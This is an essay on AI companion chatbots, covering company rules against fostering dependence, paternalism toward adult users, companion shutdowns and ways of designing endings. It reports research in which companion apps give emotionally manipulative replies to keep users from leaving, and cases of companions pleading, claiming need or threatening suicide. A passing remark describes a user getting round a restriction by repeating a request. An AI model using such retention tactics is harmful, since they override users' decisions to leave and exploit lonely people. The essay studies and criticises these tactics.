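In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec, its public rules for its models. The section discourages language likely to contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. It has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers building on the model can switch it off. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also intends its models to benefit users, not to increase revenue or keep people on the product without benefiting them.

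Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats fostering isolation as harmful and moralising as disrespectful. It lets Claude give emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* was still a draft in September 2026, when THE Journal reported that Microsoft had not yet used it in training. The code therefore cannot explain how the company's chatbots were replying at the time.

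Such rules are difficult for a model to apply because the same sentence about seeing friends may be kind to one user and insulting to another who has just described losing them. OpenAI's release notes show that it has repeatedly adjusted the tone of its models.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant becomes better at recognising distress and suggesting crisis resources |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
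| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |

OpenAI said the change of 3 March directly reflected user feedback. It came less than three weeks after the company retired GPT-4o, whose supporters had complained that its replacements were preachy. The notes do not mention these supporters, and the feedback could also have come from people who use ChatGPT for work, who dislike needless caveats too. The last change probably shortened some conversations by removing phrases that tempt people to ask for more. Companion users might take fewer invitations to continue as a sign of less interest, even though the phrases resembled a sales technique.

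A model can also become more distant without any announced change. Chu and colleagues analysed the conversations from Hwang and colleagues' four-week study, in which the chatbot ran on GPT-4.1. A language model sorted each user message into one of five types, such as distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven. The researchers then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what a system tends to favour from its behaviour.

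Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it also set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often, and challenged them less. The human checks suggest the method missed about two thirds of the replies that set a boundary, challenged the user or made a referral, so such replies were probably more common than estimated. The study did not measure whether the shift hurt anyone, but a user who confides more each week and gets fewer questions could easily feel that the companion had lost interest.

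Chu and colleagues distinguish corrective friction, their term for follow-up questions and substantive challenge, from referrals and boundary-setting. The distinction is helpful because a friend who asks "what did she actually say?" can disagree with someone and remain close to them, whereas a standard suggestion to seek support may leave both the problem and the person unchanged.

### How companion users respond

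Interviews suggest that companion users often treat these measures as obstacles. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), participants criticised companies for changing models and safeguards without explanation, which made them feel their concerns did not matter. They intended to get around restrictions and continue their relationships. The researchers therefore question whether restricting access to companionship is the best way to protect users.

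Users who object to particular safeguards do not always oppose protection itself. Participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) had mixed and conditional views of age checks and content limits, partly because some had experienced harm themselves. They shared a suspicion that companies designed safeguards more to keep up appearances or limit liability than to protect users' well-being. One participant described getting past a restriction by repeating a request. The suspicion is understandable when a safeguard annoys users who comply with it without stopping the others.

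People less attached to a particular platform said they might move to another, especially if they could take their conversation history with them. This gives companies a reason not to make their companions too reserved. A stricter rule on one app may also reduce risky conversations there without reducing the total, if the users most affected move to an app with fewer safeguards and continue them.

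*Empathy Is Not What Changed* found little difference in empathy between GPT-4o and its successors, even though users complain that the newer models are "cold" or "robotic". The paper attributes these complaints to a change in the balance between engagement and caution. The same sympathetic sentence can feel colder when a refusal to give advice follows it.

### Whether this is reactance

Much of this behaviour seems to fit the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. People who feel that someone is threatening their freedom may get angry, argue with the message, want the forbidden thing more or do it in defiance. The theory predicts that a warning that sounds like an order can backfire even when its advice is good.

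Researchers have measured reactance to chatbots, though not among people attached to one. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared three ways for a chatbot to encourage a change in behaviour. Polite feedback produced less reactance and stronger intentions to change than direct feedback, but participants found the polite chatbot unsurprising and unengaging. A third version seemed to let its real opinion slip out by accident. Participants found it funnier and more engaging, but it still provoked reactance.

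A blunt notice that someone is too dependent on a companion might therefore provoke more resistance than a gentle one, which might be easier to ignore. The people in that study got advice about their habits from a chatbot they had no bond with. People who get the same advice from their companion might listen more because they trust it, or they might be more hurt.

Reactance among companion users remains an inference. Lai found more rights language in #Keep4o posts that described OpenAI's decision as forced, but counted words and did not ask the writers whether they felt their freedom was threatened. Interviewees who planned to get around safeguards may have felt reactance, or they may have wanted to keep talking to someone they loved.

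An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give all participants the same cautious reply but let a random half choose beforehand whether to receive such replies, then measure anger, feelings of rejection and the wish to continue. If reactance is the main cause, people who agreed to the caution should mind it much less than those who had no choice. If both groups are equally upset, the problem is what the companion said.

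## The objection that protection overrides adults' own choices

Many adults who lose an AI companion, or find that it has become cautious, object that the decision should have been theirs. They are objecting to what philosophers call paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because the one interfering believes it will do that person good.

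Some changes that users call paternalistic don't meet the last condition. Lai quotes a #Keep4o supporter who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. But OpenAI gave product reasons for removing GPT-4o, and dropping a product to sell a newer one may be inconsiderate without being paternalistic. The objection applies much better to safety routing, warnings about dependence, and rules that stop adults from using companions in order to protect them.

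### The case for leaving adults alone

Suppose Helen, who is 45 and lives alone, talks to a companion for five hours a day and says it helps. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others. On his view, Helen's friends may reason or plead with her, or tell her she is wasting her life, but no one may force her to stop for her own good. If she neglected a young child to talk to the companion, Mill would let society punish her for the neglect. He likewise thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though a private citizen should not be punished just for being drunk.

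Mill's main practical argument is that Helen knows far more about her own life than any official does. She remembers what her evenings were like before she had the companion. A regulator has to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong, or may be right about most people but not about Helen. The argument is a serious one for companions because Helen may have talked to hers for far longer than any trial has lasted.

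Mill also thought that the public is usually wrong when it interferes in private conduct, because people judge others by their own tastes. Many people find a romance with a chatbot sad or ridiculous, and they may need little evidence to conclude that it is harmful.

In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, family law scholar Clare Huntington says the law gives adults wide latitude to consent to all kinds of relationships. No official would stop an adult from spending five hours a day with a selfish human boyfriend.

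A restriction would also take the most from the lonely people it is meant to help. Helen might lose the only conversation she has on most days, while someone with a husband and close friends would lose a pastime. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with fewer close contacts offline were more likely to seek companionship from it.

Users also object that restrictions treat them as ill. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI stressed that they had chosen their relationships, and rejected descriptions of the relationships as pathological substitutes for real ones. If a company assumes that five hours a day is a symptom, it can dismiss Helen's statement that the companion helps her as another symptom, so nothing she says about her own life counts as evidence.

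These arguments put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere, but they don't rule out all interference. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that an argument from good consequences can support only a presumption against interfering. If the reason for leaving Helen alone is that adults usually know best, strong evidence that she is mistaken would be a reason to step in. Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill, based on the absolute value of free choice, but thinks even this one allows some paternalism.

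### Knowledge, voluntariness and a person's own aims

Mill himself allowed one kind of interference with adults. A passer-by may pull back someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they do not want to fall into the river. Once the person knows about the danger, they may cross.

In a section of *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* first published in 1971, Joel Feinberg turned this into a general test. A choice is fully voluntary if the person knows the relevant facts and acts without coercion or compulsion. Misinformation, clouded judgement, great excitement or immaturity makes it less voluntary, and most choices fall between the extremes. Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves when their choice is largely involuntary, or stop them briefly to find out whether it is.

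He applied the test to a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, the state may refuse it, because he is not choosing to be harmed. If he wants the drug because it is harmful, his wish is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong until he convinces an impartial panel otherwise. If he accepts a risk like that of smoking for pleasure, the state may keep confronting him with the medical facts and may even tax the drug. But the state should not ban the drug, because that would replace the patient's informed judgement of what is worthwhile with its own.

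Feinberg's view of Helen would depend on what she says when asked about the risks. If she insists that heavy use can't harm anyone, she may be misinformed, but nobody can correct her as confidently as a doctor could, because the research is still mixed. If she says that she may end up seeing fewer people and that the companion is worth it, she resembles the smoker, though the danger to her is much less certain.

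Feinberg also held that whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, how likely and valuable the benefit is, and whether there is a safer way to get that benefit. Officials can gather evidence about most of these, but Helen is the best judge of how much the conversations are worth to her. The available alternatives also differ between people, and some have no friend to call instead.

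The distinction between "soft" and "hard" paternalism is easy to confuse with the one between "weak" and "strong" paternalism. The first concerns whether the person's choice is voluntary, and the second concerns whether the interference corrects the person's means or their ends.

| Position | When it allows interference | What it would allow in Helen's case |
|---|---|---|
| Mill's harm principle | To prevent harm to others, or to protect someone from a danger they do not know about | Arguing with her and warning her, but not stopping her |
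| Soft paternalism | When the choice is not voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is | Interrupting to check that she knows the risks and is able to stop, then respecting her answer |
| Hard paternalism | Sometimes even when the choice is informed and voluntary | Capping her hours if the expected harm is great enough |
| Weak paternalism | When someone's chosen means are likely to defeat their own ends | Limiting her use if she wants human friends and the companion is costing her them |
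| Strong paternalism | Also when someone's ends are mistaken | Limiting her use even if she would rather have the companion than friends |

Feinberg later defended the soft position. As *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains, he held that harm to oneself is never a good reason for a criminal ban if the choice to risk it is sufficiently voluntary.

Many protective measures do not distinguish between helping users reach their own goals and steering them toward someone else's. If a user hopes that the companion will give her the confidence to make friends, a reminder that she has turned down two dinners this month helps her with something she wants. If she would rather talk to the companion than go to dinner, the same reminder promotes somebody else's idea of a good life. China's ban on services that damage users' real relationships has this problem too, because an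 adult may have decided that a particular relationship was not worth keeping.

### Whether dependence undermines the choice

One reply to Helen is that she has become dependent and so is not choosing freely. Feinberg held that compulsion makes a choice less voluntary, so this reply is convincing if she has repeatedly tried and failed to cut down to an hour a day. A limit would then support her own decision. The Doubao user who told Sixth Tone that she was addicted to an agent modelled on her former boyfriend seems closer to this situation than Helen does.

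Spending five hours a day with an AI companion is not in itself evidence of compulsion, and neither is needing someone. Feinberg thought Mill's principle probably protected even a neurotic man's choice to marry a woman who would satisfy his neurotic needs and make him very unhappy. If that choice deserves protection, Helen's cannot lose it merely because she is strongly attached to her companion.

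*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities emerge only through use. A user may have downloaded the app out of curiosity and never decided to build her evenings around it, so her agreement on the first day is little evidence that she accepts her life as it is now. That is a good reason to ask her again after some months, but a weak one for overruling her answer, since friendships and marriages also grow in ways that nobody planned.

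A more ambitious argument is that restricting Helen now would protect her freedom later. Mill used it against letting people sell themselves into slavery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to drugs that destroy the mind. In both cases, people lose all ability to make later choices. Research on companions has not found anything comparable in ordinary users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the concern that companions may reduce autonomy by creating emotional dependence, but calls the evidence on their psychological and social effects mixed.

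### Companies already steer users

Another reply is that companies already influence Helen, so leaving her alone would not free her from influence. The best evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examines what happens when users say goodbye. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones.

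For their audit, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation.

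The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. The audit used brief conversations with new accounts or fresh chats, so it can't show how often a companion treats a long-standing user this way. It also can't show that each company intended these replies, because a model asked to play a possessive character may produce them without specific instructions. Flourish's result does suggest that companies can avoid them.

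De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
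| It wants to say "one more thing" first | 3.60 | 98 |
| It role-plays grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| It says it exists only for the user and begs them to stay | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly one. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, mainly by making people curious. Several others angered people, who wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many were still polite to the chatbot.

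In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who got it were more curious than people who got an ordinary goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more.

The effect of manipulation on time is easy to exaggerate. The reported increase in engagement of up to 14 times refers to messages. The time people stayed rose about sixfold, and the best tactic added 82 seconds. If Helen said goodbye ten times a day and that tactic worked every time, it would account for about 14 minutes of her five hours. However, the participants had only just met the chatbot, and guilt might work better on someone who loves it.

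Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. So few interviews cannot show how common this is, but the pressure on some long-term users is probably much worse than a delayed goodbye.

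If an app manipulates Helen, her five hours are weaker evidence of what she wants, because some of that time may come after she has decided to stop. Manipulation is also a strong reason to restrict companies. Mill defended the freedom of adults who are "not forced or deceived", and a rule that requires an app to let users leave when they say goodbye enforces a choice they have just made. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues for similar reasons for banning undisclosed promotion in affectionate conversations. Helen cannot discount a companion's recommendation if she does not know that somebody paid for it.

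Users may not be able to solve this problem by choosing better apps. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who read the "one more thing" reply rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely to say they would stop using the app. The most effective tactic therefore seems unlikely to drive many users away.

None of this is a good argument for taking the companion away. If the wrong is pressuring Helen to stay, the remedy is to stop pressuring her. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a broader remedy, a duty of loyalty for chatbot companies like the one a professional adviser owes a client. It acknowledges that a loyal chatbot might sometimes act against what the user says they want, and argues that the chatbot should advise and leave the decision to the user. A duty to pursue Helen's real interests could easily become a justification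 for overruling her, whereas a duty not to exploit her respects her choices.

### Minors and discontinued products

Hardly anyone in this debate applies the objection fully to children. Mill limited his principle to adults, and Feinberg counted immature reasoning among the things that make a choice less voluntary. Huntington told Columbia Law School that one companion, called "Possessive Boyfriend", matched every warning sign on a domestic violence hotline's list. An adult may choose such a character as fiction, but she questions whether a company should be able to sell it to a 13-year-old.

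This does not settle whether a complete ban is good for minors. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that bans block legitimate uses. It prefers better parental controls and customisation, and objects that bans require age verification, which also affects adults. Helen may have to prove her age to an app where she shares her most private thoughts. That is a real burden, but a much smaller one than losing the companion, and it is not paternalism towards her because its purpose is to protect children.

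Companies can also reply that nobody is entitled to a product forever. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) concludes that respect for people's choices should not extend to marrying an AI, even if it were reliable and superintelligent. Cheong argues that marriage joins families and makes each partner vulnerable to the other, whereas a companion depends on company policy and regular payments, which makes the relationship "a subscription". Cheong prefers specific legal protections for people in such relationships.

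Helen could accept all this and still have a complaint. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, compares a companion company to a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' trust. The firm cannot encourage a client to rely on it for years and then point to a disclaimer in the contract. It has obligations because it created that reliance and profited from it, though it does not have to continue the service forever.

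Lange thinks companions raise a further problem. Helen could ask a friend who turned cold for an explanation, but if a company makes her companion cold, the companion did not make the decision and cannot answer for it, and the company is outside the relationship. Helen always knew she was using a commercial product, but Lange answers that companies design the memory, warmth and personal attention to make people rely on a companion despite knowing this. That answer is convincing for an app whose characters promise to be there always, but less so for a company that says from the start how long a model will last. Lange also thinks companies have similar but weaker obligations when people foreseeably use their general assistants as companions.

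The point that nobody is owed a product explains why a company may stop offering an AI companion, but not why a government may forbid another company from offering one to a willing adult.

### When a warning, a limit or a removal is justified

Warnings are the easiest measure to defend. Mill said that others may force their advice on an adult, as long as the adult makes the final decision, and Feinberg wanted smokers to see constant reminders of the dangers. But Feinberg could ask for that because the dangers of smoking were well established. An honest warning to Helen would say that some studies link heavy use to greater loneliness, and that researchers do not know which causes the other. Telling her that she is dependent would require evidence about her. Mill also expected independent-minded people to defy control of their private lives by doing the opposite, much as Brehm's theory of reactance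 predicted a century later.

A limit needs a better reason, because it stops Helen from doing something she has chosen. It is justified if she asked for it, or if she has tried to cut down and cannot. A short interruption is justified if there is serious doubt that she is choosing freely. For example, if she told the companion that she wanted to die, Feinberg's view would support stepping in at once, because he thought others should presume such a wish to be involuntary until someone shows otherwise. A two-hour cap on every adult has no such justification, unless evidence emerges that most heavy users cannot stop.

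Removing a companion for Helen's own good would require evidence of serious harm, a reason to doubt that her choice is voluntary, and the failure of milder measures. Current evidence about heavy use does not come close to meeting these conditions for adults in general.

A better argument for some removals concerns other users. If a model sometimes encourages suicidal people and the company can neither fix it nor tell reliably who is at risk, keeping the model available for Helen endangers those people. The company could then remove it without claiming to know what is good for her. It would have to show that it had tried to make the model safe, and it would have no reason to suggest that she was ill.

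### What distress at a removal proves

Users' distress when a companion is removed does not show whether it was helping them or they had become dependent on it, because people would be upset in either case, as they are when a hearing aid breaks or a smoker runs out of cigarettes. Defenders of companions nonetheless often take the distress as proof of help, and critics take it as proof of dependence.

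Probability theory makes the point more exact. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation:

*odds after seeing distress = odds before × (chance of distress if dependent ÷ chance of distress if helped)*

A user's distress at losing a companion can be weak evidence of harmful dependence, because people whom the companion was simply helping may be distressed too. As an invented example, suppose the loss would distress 70% of harmfully dependent users and 60% of those it was simply helping. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should raise their estimate of dependence from 50% to only about 54% after seeing a user's distress. If the two percentages were equal, the distress should not change their estimate at all.

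The calculation also assumes the explanations are mutually exclusive, but a companion can both help someone and make them dependent. Distress can have other causes, such as a broken promise or losing something the user had paid for. Lange notes that users who save records and compare versions to hold on to a companion may look unhealthily dependent, when they may be responding sensibly to a company that can change the companion at any time.

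Users' distress does show that the removal hurt them. That hurt matters whichever explanation is right, just as the pain of an operation matters even if the operation was necessary.

To decide between the explanations, researchers need observations that the two predict differently. Some should come from before the removal, such as whether the person had tried and failed to cut down, or had given up friends they wanted to keep. Others should come from comparing Helen, months later, with similar people who kept their companions. She should be lonelier or coping less well than they are if the companion was helping her, and doing better if it was holding her back, even if she was miserable at first.

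A company that has already decided to retire a companion could allow this comparison by withdrawing it from randomly chosen groups of users a few months apart. Researchers could then compare people who had lost the companion with people who still had it. If the first group were worse off, researchers would still need to separate the loss of a useful support from the shock of a sudden ending, perhaps by withdrawing the companion gradually from some users. The study would also help show whether some people benefit from the removal while others suffer, which an average would hide.

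### Keeping a companion, being consulted and getting notice

Protesters often make several demands at once, and someone who rejects one may wrongly conclude that the others fail too. #Keep4o's supporters, for example, wanted both access to the model and an explanation of OpenAI's decisions. A right to keep a companion, a right to be consulted about changes, and a right to notice and data each need a separate argument.

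The right to keep a companion is the hardest to defend against a company, because the company would have to maintain an old model for as long as anyone loved it. The right is much easier to defend against a government. If another company will provide the companion, or Helen can run one on her own computer, Mill's argument applies directly and the state needs a strong reason to stop her. If she controls the companion's behaviour herself, that would also avoid Lange's main worry, because no company could change the companion.

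The argument for consulting users is that they know how changes would affect them. Helen can tell a company which change would ruin the companion for her and which she would hardly notice. The company doesn't have to do what she says, and it shouldn't assume that the most vocal users represent everyone else. Lange proposes an independent review of changes that affect established relationships, which could also consider people who would never join a campaign.

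Giving users notice and their data requires the least of a company. Lange argues that a company that cannot guarantee a lasting companion should either not imply that it will last or provide help such as advance notice and a copy of the conversation history. This claim does not depend on whether companions are good for people, so someone who thinks Helen should give hers up can still agree that she should know when it will end and be able to save what she wrote. The main exception to advance notice is urgent danger. A company that discovers its model is encouraging users to kill themselves should not keep it running for a month so that everyone can say goodbye, but it can still let them keep their conversations.

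## Ways to change or limit a companion that leave users a say

A company that worries about Helen's five hours a day with her companion has options between leaving her alone and taking the companion away. It could let her set her own limit, ask her from time to time how things are going, or step in only when she seems to be in danger. If it has to remove the companion, it can give her time to prepare and a copy of the conversations. Researchers have proposed many measures like these, but hardly anyone has tested them on people who already have a companion.

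| Measure, from least to most restrictive | What it protects against | What the user still decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits users set for themselves | Using the companion more than they mean to | Whether to have a limit, and how strict | No known trial with companion users |
| Check-ins users sign up for | Drifting into heavy use without choosing it | How often to answer, and what to change | No known trial |
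| Safeguards triggered by signs of risk | Suicide, self-harm and other crises | Often little at the time, though users could choose in advance | Safer replies in OpenAI's tests, but no results on users' lives |
| Age-specific rules | Harm to children | Almost everything for adults, much less for minors | No published follow-up of teenagers who lost access |
| Removal with support | A companion the company cannot make safe | What to keep and how to say goodbye, but not whether it ends | One small experiment on warnings, and comparisons of Reddit forums |

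### Limits and check-ins that users choose

Helen might decide to stop at eleven at night or to keep Sundays free. The company then has to decide how easily she can change her mind. If she can cancel the limit with one tap, it will fail on the evenings she set it for, but if she can never cancel it, she no longer has a say in it. One compromise would be to let her loosen the limit whenever she likes but have the change start the next day, so that a decision she made calmly would hold for that evening.

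Limits can also apply to the companion's behavior. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts about companions that drifted into unwanted romantic roles. In response, they called for memory that users control, relational boundaries that the companion respects, and technical and emotional help with leaving. For example, a teenager could tell the app that a character must stay a friend, without losing the rest of the relationship.

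The closest evidence on time limits comes from Zhao and colleagues' trial, in which loneliness fell slightly, but the volunteers mostly used AI for work and were paid to give it up. Kelly and colleagues propose letting users of mental health chatbots taper off at their own pace. They cite a meta-analysis in which personalised digital programmes had better engagement and results, but acknowledge that this evidence is indirect.

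Check-ins suit people whose use grew without any clear decision. Helen could have the app ask her every three months whether she sees her friends as often as she wants to. The question should probably come from the company, because she may not want to tell a companion she loves that she would like to spend less time with it.

### Safeguards for people in danger and for children

Kelly and colleagues recommend sorting users by risk before a service ends. Someone with suicidal thoughts, severe depression or a recent crisis would get a longer taper, an earlier referral and, where possible, a human who oversees the transition. The researchers want the basic safeguards to work without clinicians, because people often use these services when no clinician is available.

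Users could keep some control by deciding in advance what should happen in a crisis, as some psychiatric patients do. A user might name a friend for the company to contact, or tell the chatbot to ask what help they would accept before it gives them a helpline number. The company would still need a default for users who had made no plan, and for emergencies in which a user's plan was clearly not working.

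Age-specific rules don't change adults' companions, though adults have to prove their age. The rules take most of the choice away from minors, but a company can still let a 16-year-old save conversations and decide how to spend the last few weeks with the companion. With younger children, much depends on how the company helps their parents, as the shutdown of a robot called Moxie showed.

### The shutdown of Moxie

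Moxie was a companion robot for children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, closed after a funding round failed. Families had bought the robot, but Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* explains that its main functions relied on data centres, where answering every question cost the company money.

*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examined Embodied's public messages and users' online reactions. The researchers found no structured way for children to part from the robot. Parents had to explain the loss, deal with their children's feelings and handle the technical problems. The researchers recommend that companies plan a robot's ending as carefully as they plan a child's first meeting with it.

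Embodied had done more than many companies do. It announced the shutdown in advance and released OpenMoxie, which was intended to let a community of users preserve the robot's basic functions. Do and colleagues therefore rated the event as low-risk on both communication and transition support. The two studies are compatible because Do and colleagues asked only whether a company had provided any useful resource. A tool that requires technical skill can meet that standard even when a parent cannot use it to keep the robot working and the child is upset.

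In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people in the United States who was responsible when Moxie shut down. Respondents divided the responsibility among the company, parents, developers and government, and their answers varied with their politics and whether they had children. Sharing responsibility makes sense, but the parties can do very different things, since parents can comfort a child but only the company knows in advance when the servers will stop.

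### Does a warning help?

In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 26 people interact with an AI companion that then ended the interaction either suddenly or after advance notice. People who got notice felt significantly less loss (p = .011), and the difference was clearest for sadness. Notice accounted for about a quarter of the variation in loss that remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences (partial eta squared = .252).

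The warning seemed to help strongly attached people most. It reduced their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. But if about half of the participants counted as strongly attached, each figure comes from comparing six or seven people with six or seven others, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no commercial disadvantage to giving notice, though an experiment this small could have missed one.

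The result is a good reason to warn people, since a warning is easy to give. But it cannot show whether someone who has had a companion for two years needs a week's notice or three months', or whether a warning only moves the distress to the day of the announcement.

Advance notice also does not give users a say in the ending, and chatbot companies rarely seek their agreement. Kelly and colleagues cite a study of human counselling in which clients felt better prepared, and were less disappointed and worried, when they and the counsellor had agreed to stop than when the counsellor decided alone or something else forced the ending.

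Some companies might fear that telling people at the start that a companion is temporary would spoil it. Kelly and colleagues take this worry seriously, but point out that fewer people drop out of time-limited psychotherapy than open-ended therapy. An end date may give clients a reason to get on with the work, though it might do much less for someone who wants a partner.

### Planned endings and gradual withdrawal

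Kelly and colleagues' framework separates whether the developer planned a change from whether users knew about it.

| | Users know beforehand | Users do not know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer planned it** | A guided ending, with a date and time to prepare | A silent change, such as an unannounced safety patch |
| **The developer did not plan it** | An emergency ending with brief notice, such as after a security incident | A sudden loss, such as a server failure or insolvency |

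The distinction is useful because a change that is routine for the company can shock everyone else. Replika's filters would count as a silent change if, as its chief executive said, the company had long been developing them. Companies have the least excuse for silent changes because they already have the information users need.

For planned endings, the researchers recommend "scaffold then fade". At first, the chatbot gives frequent, structured support. Over time, it contacts the user less and leaves more to them, such as setting goals or using a coping technique without a prompt. Repeated reminders count down to the end, and check-ins help the user plan what comes next. The user should agree to all this before starting.

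When there is no time to end a service gradually, Kelly and colleagues suggest a short closing message that acknowledges the user's attachment, explains why the service is ending and lists other help. They also suggest letting users download their conversations, along with a summary of the skills they practised and a crisis plan. The researchers think continued access may be better than even the best-planned ending, and they acknowledge that their framework still needs validation.

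Fading suits a therapy app much better than a romantic companion. A therapy app can be designed to become unnecessary, but Helen may have no goal that needing her companion less would help her reach. Fading could even recreate the ambiguous loss that advance notice is supposed to prevent, because a partner who replies less and less may seem to have lost interest. A company that fades out a companion should probably reduce the hours it is available without changing the persona's manner.

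### Four principles for designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four design principles and illustrate them with mock-up screens. Their example companion is a cloud, which they chose because people expect clouds to form and disperse.

To give users closure rather than ambiguous loss, the app makes the ending explicit and lets users start it themselves. In one mock-up, a user who has overcome social anxiety and contacted a friend is invited to end the relationship with the companion. In another, the companion proposes the ending and tells the user that they will keep the skills they practised.

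The principle *restoration, not rumination* draws on the Dual Process Model of grief, in which people who adapt well alternate between facing a loss and getting on with life. The app lets users mourn, then reviews what they have learned and suggests something new. This is meant to interrupt the repeated attempts at repair that some users got stuck in after their companion changed.

A companion app can use role-play to help users rehearse real situations, such as approaching a possible friend at lunch, rather than to simulate intimacy. A label and an exit button stay on the screen, and afterwards the app asks what the user learned.

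To support relatedness rather than dependency, the app points out kind or brave things the user has done for other people, suggests getting back in touch with a friend, and opens a box for writing the message.

Nobody has tested whether these designs work. The argument for closure is based partly on the finding that people who ended the relationship themselves seemed better able to move on, but a companion that proposes the ending takes some of that decision away from them. Another mock-up offers a group ritual that honours the companion while stating that it was not real, which a woman who has called her companion her husband for three years may not want to hear.

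The researchers acknowledge that some people use companions because human relationships seem out of reach, and that these users may have none to turn to if a design moves them away from their companions.

Their advice to companies depends less on a view of what relationships people should have. They recommend assessing how users will interpret a change before releasing it, running old and new models side by side for a while, and letting people export their records in open, readable formats. These steps would help even someone who intends to keep a companion for life.

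### What companies have promised

OpenAI's promise of "plenty of notice" set no minimum, and by October the company had not answered the request to preserve GPT-4o's weights.

Anthropic went further on preservation by committing in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing a model's weights does not let anyone talk to it, but makes it possible to bring the model back. In February 2026, Anthropic also said it would keep Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after its retirement, which is closer to what #Keep4o's supporters wanted. It did not promise the same for other models.

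Other companies have helped users with particular endings. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations when the company turned to business products, and ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to save or move their characters. But in February 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues wrote that no major companion platform had deliberately designed how users' relationships with their companions end.

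Any such promise also depends on the company's survival. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and warned that it might shut down the service if it found no buyer willing to run it, according to *Character.AI Files for Bankruptcy Weeks After Disney Hired Its Former CEO* (Gil, 2026). On 2 December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its consumer platform, including its AI models, with a bid of more than $32 million, and that the platform would keep operating (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

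The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. If it approves, users may avoid a shutdown, but the new owner could still change the characters, the models or the price. A company that promises three months of access after a closure should also set aside the money to run the servers for that long.

### Removing a romantic persona

Suppose an app has a romantic persona called Adrian, with 40,000 adult users. In long relationships, Adrian becomes possessive, discouraging users from seeing their friends and pleading with them when they try to leave. The company has rewritten Adrian's instructions twice without success and decides to remove the persona. It can check its plan against Do and colleagues' four risk factors.

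| Risk factor | Removal without warning | Removal with notice and support |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | High | High, because users still lose the persona |
| Population vulnerability | Low | Low, because the app serves adults in general |
| Communication deficit | High | Low, if users learn what will happen and when |
| Transition-support deficit | High | Low, if users get practical help |

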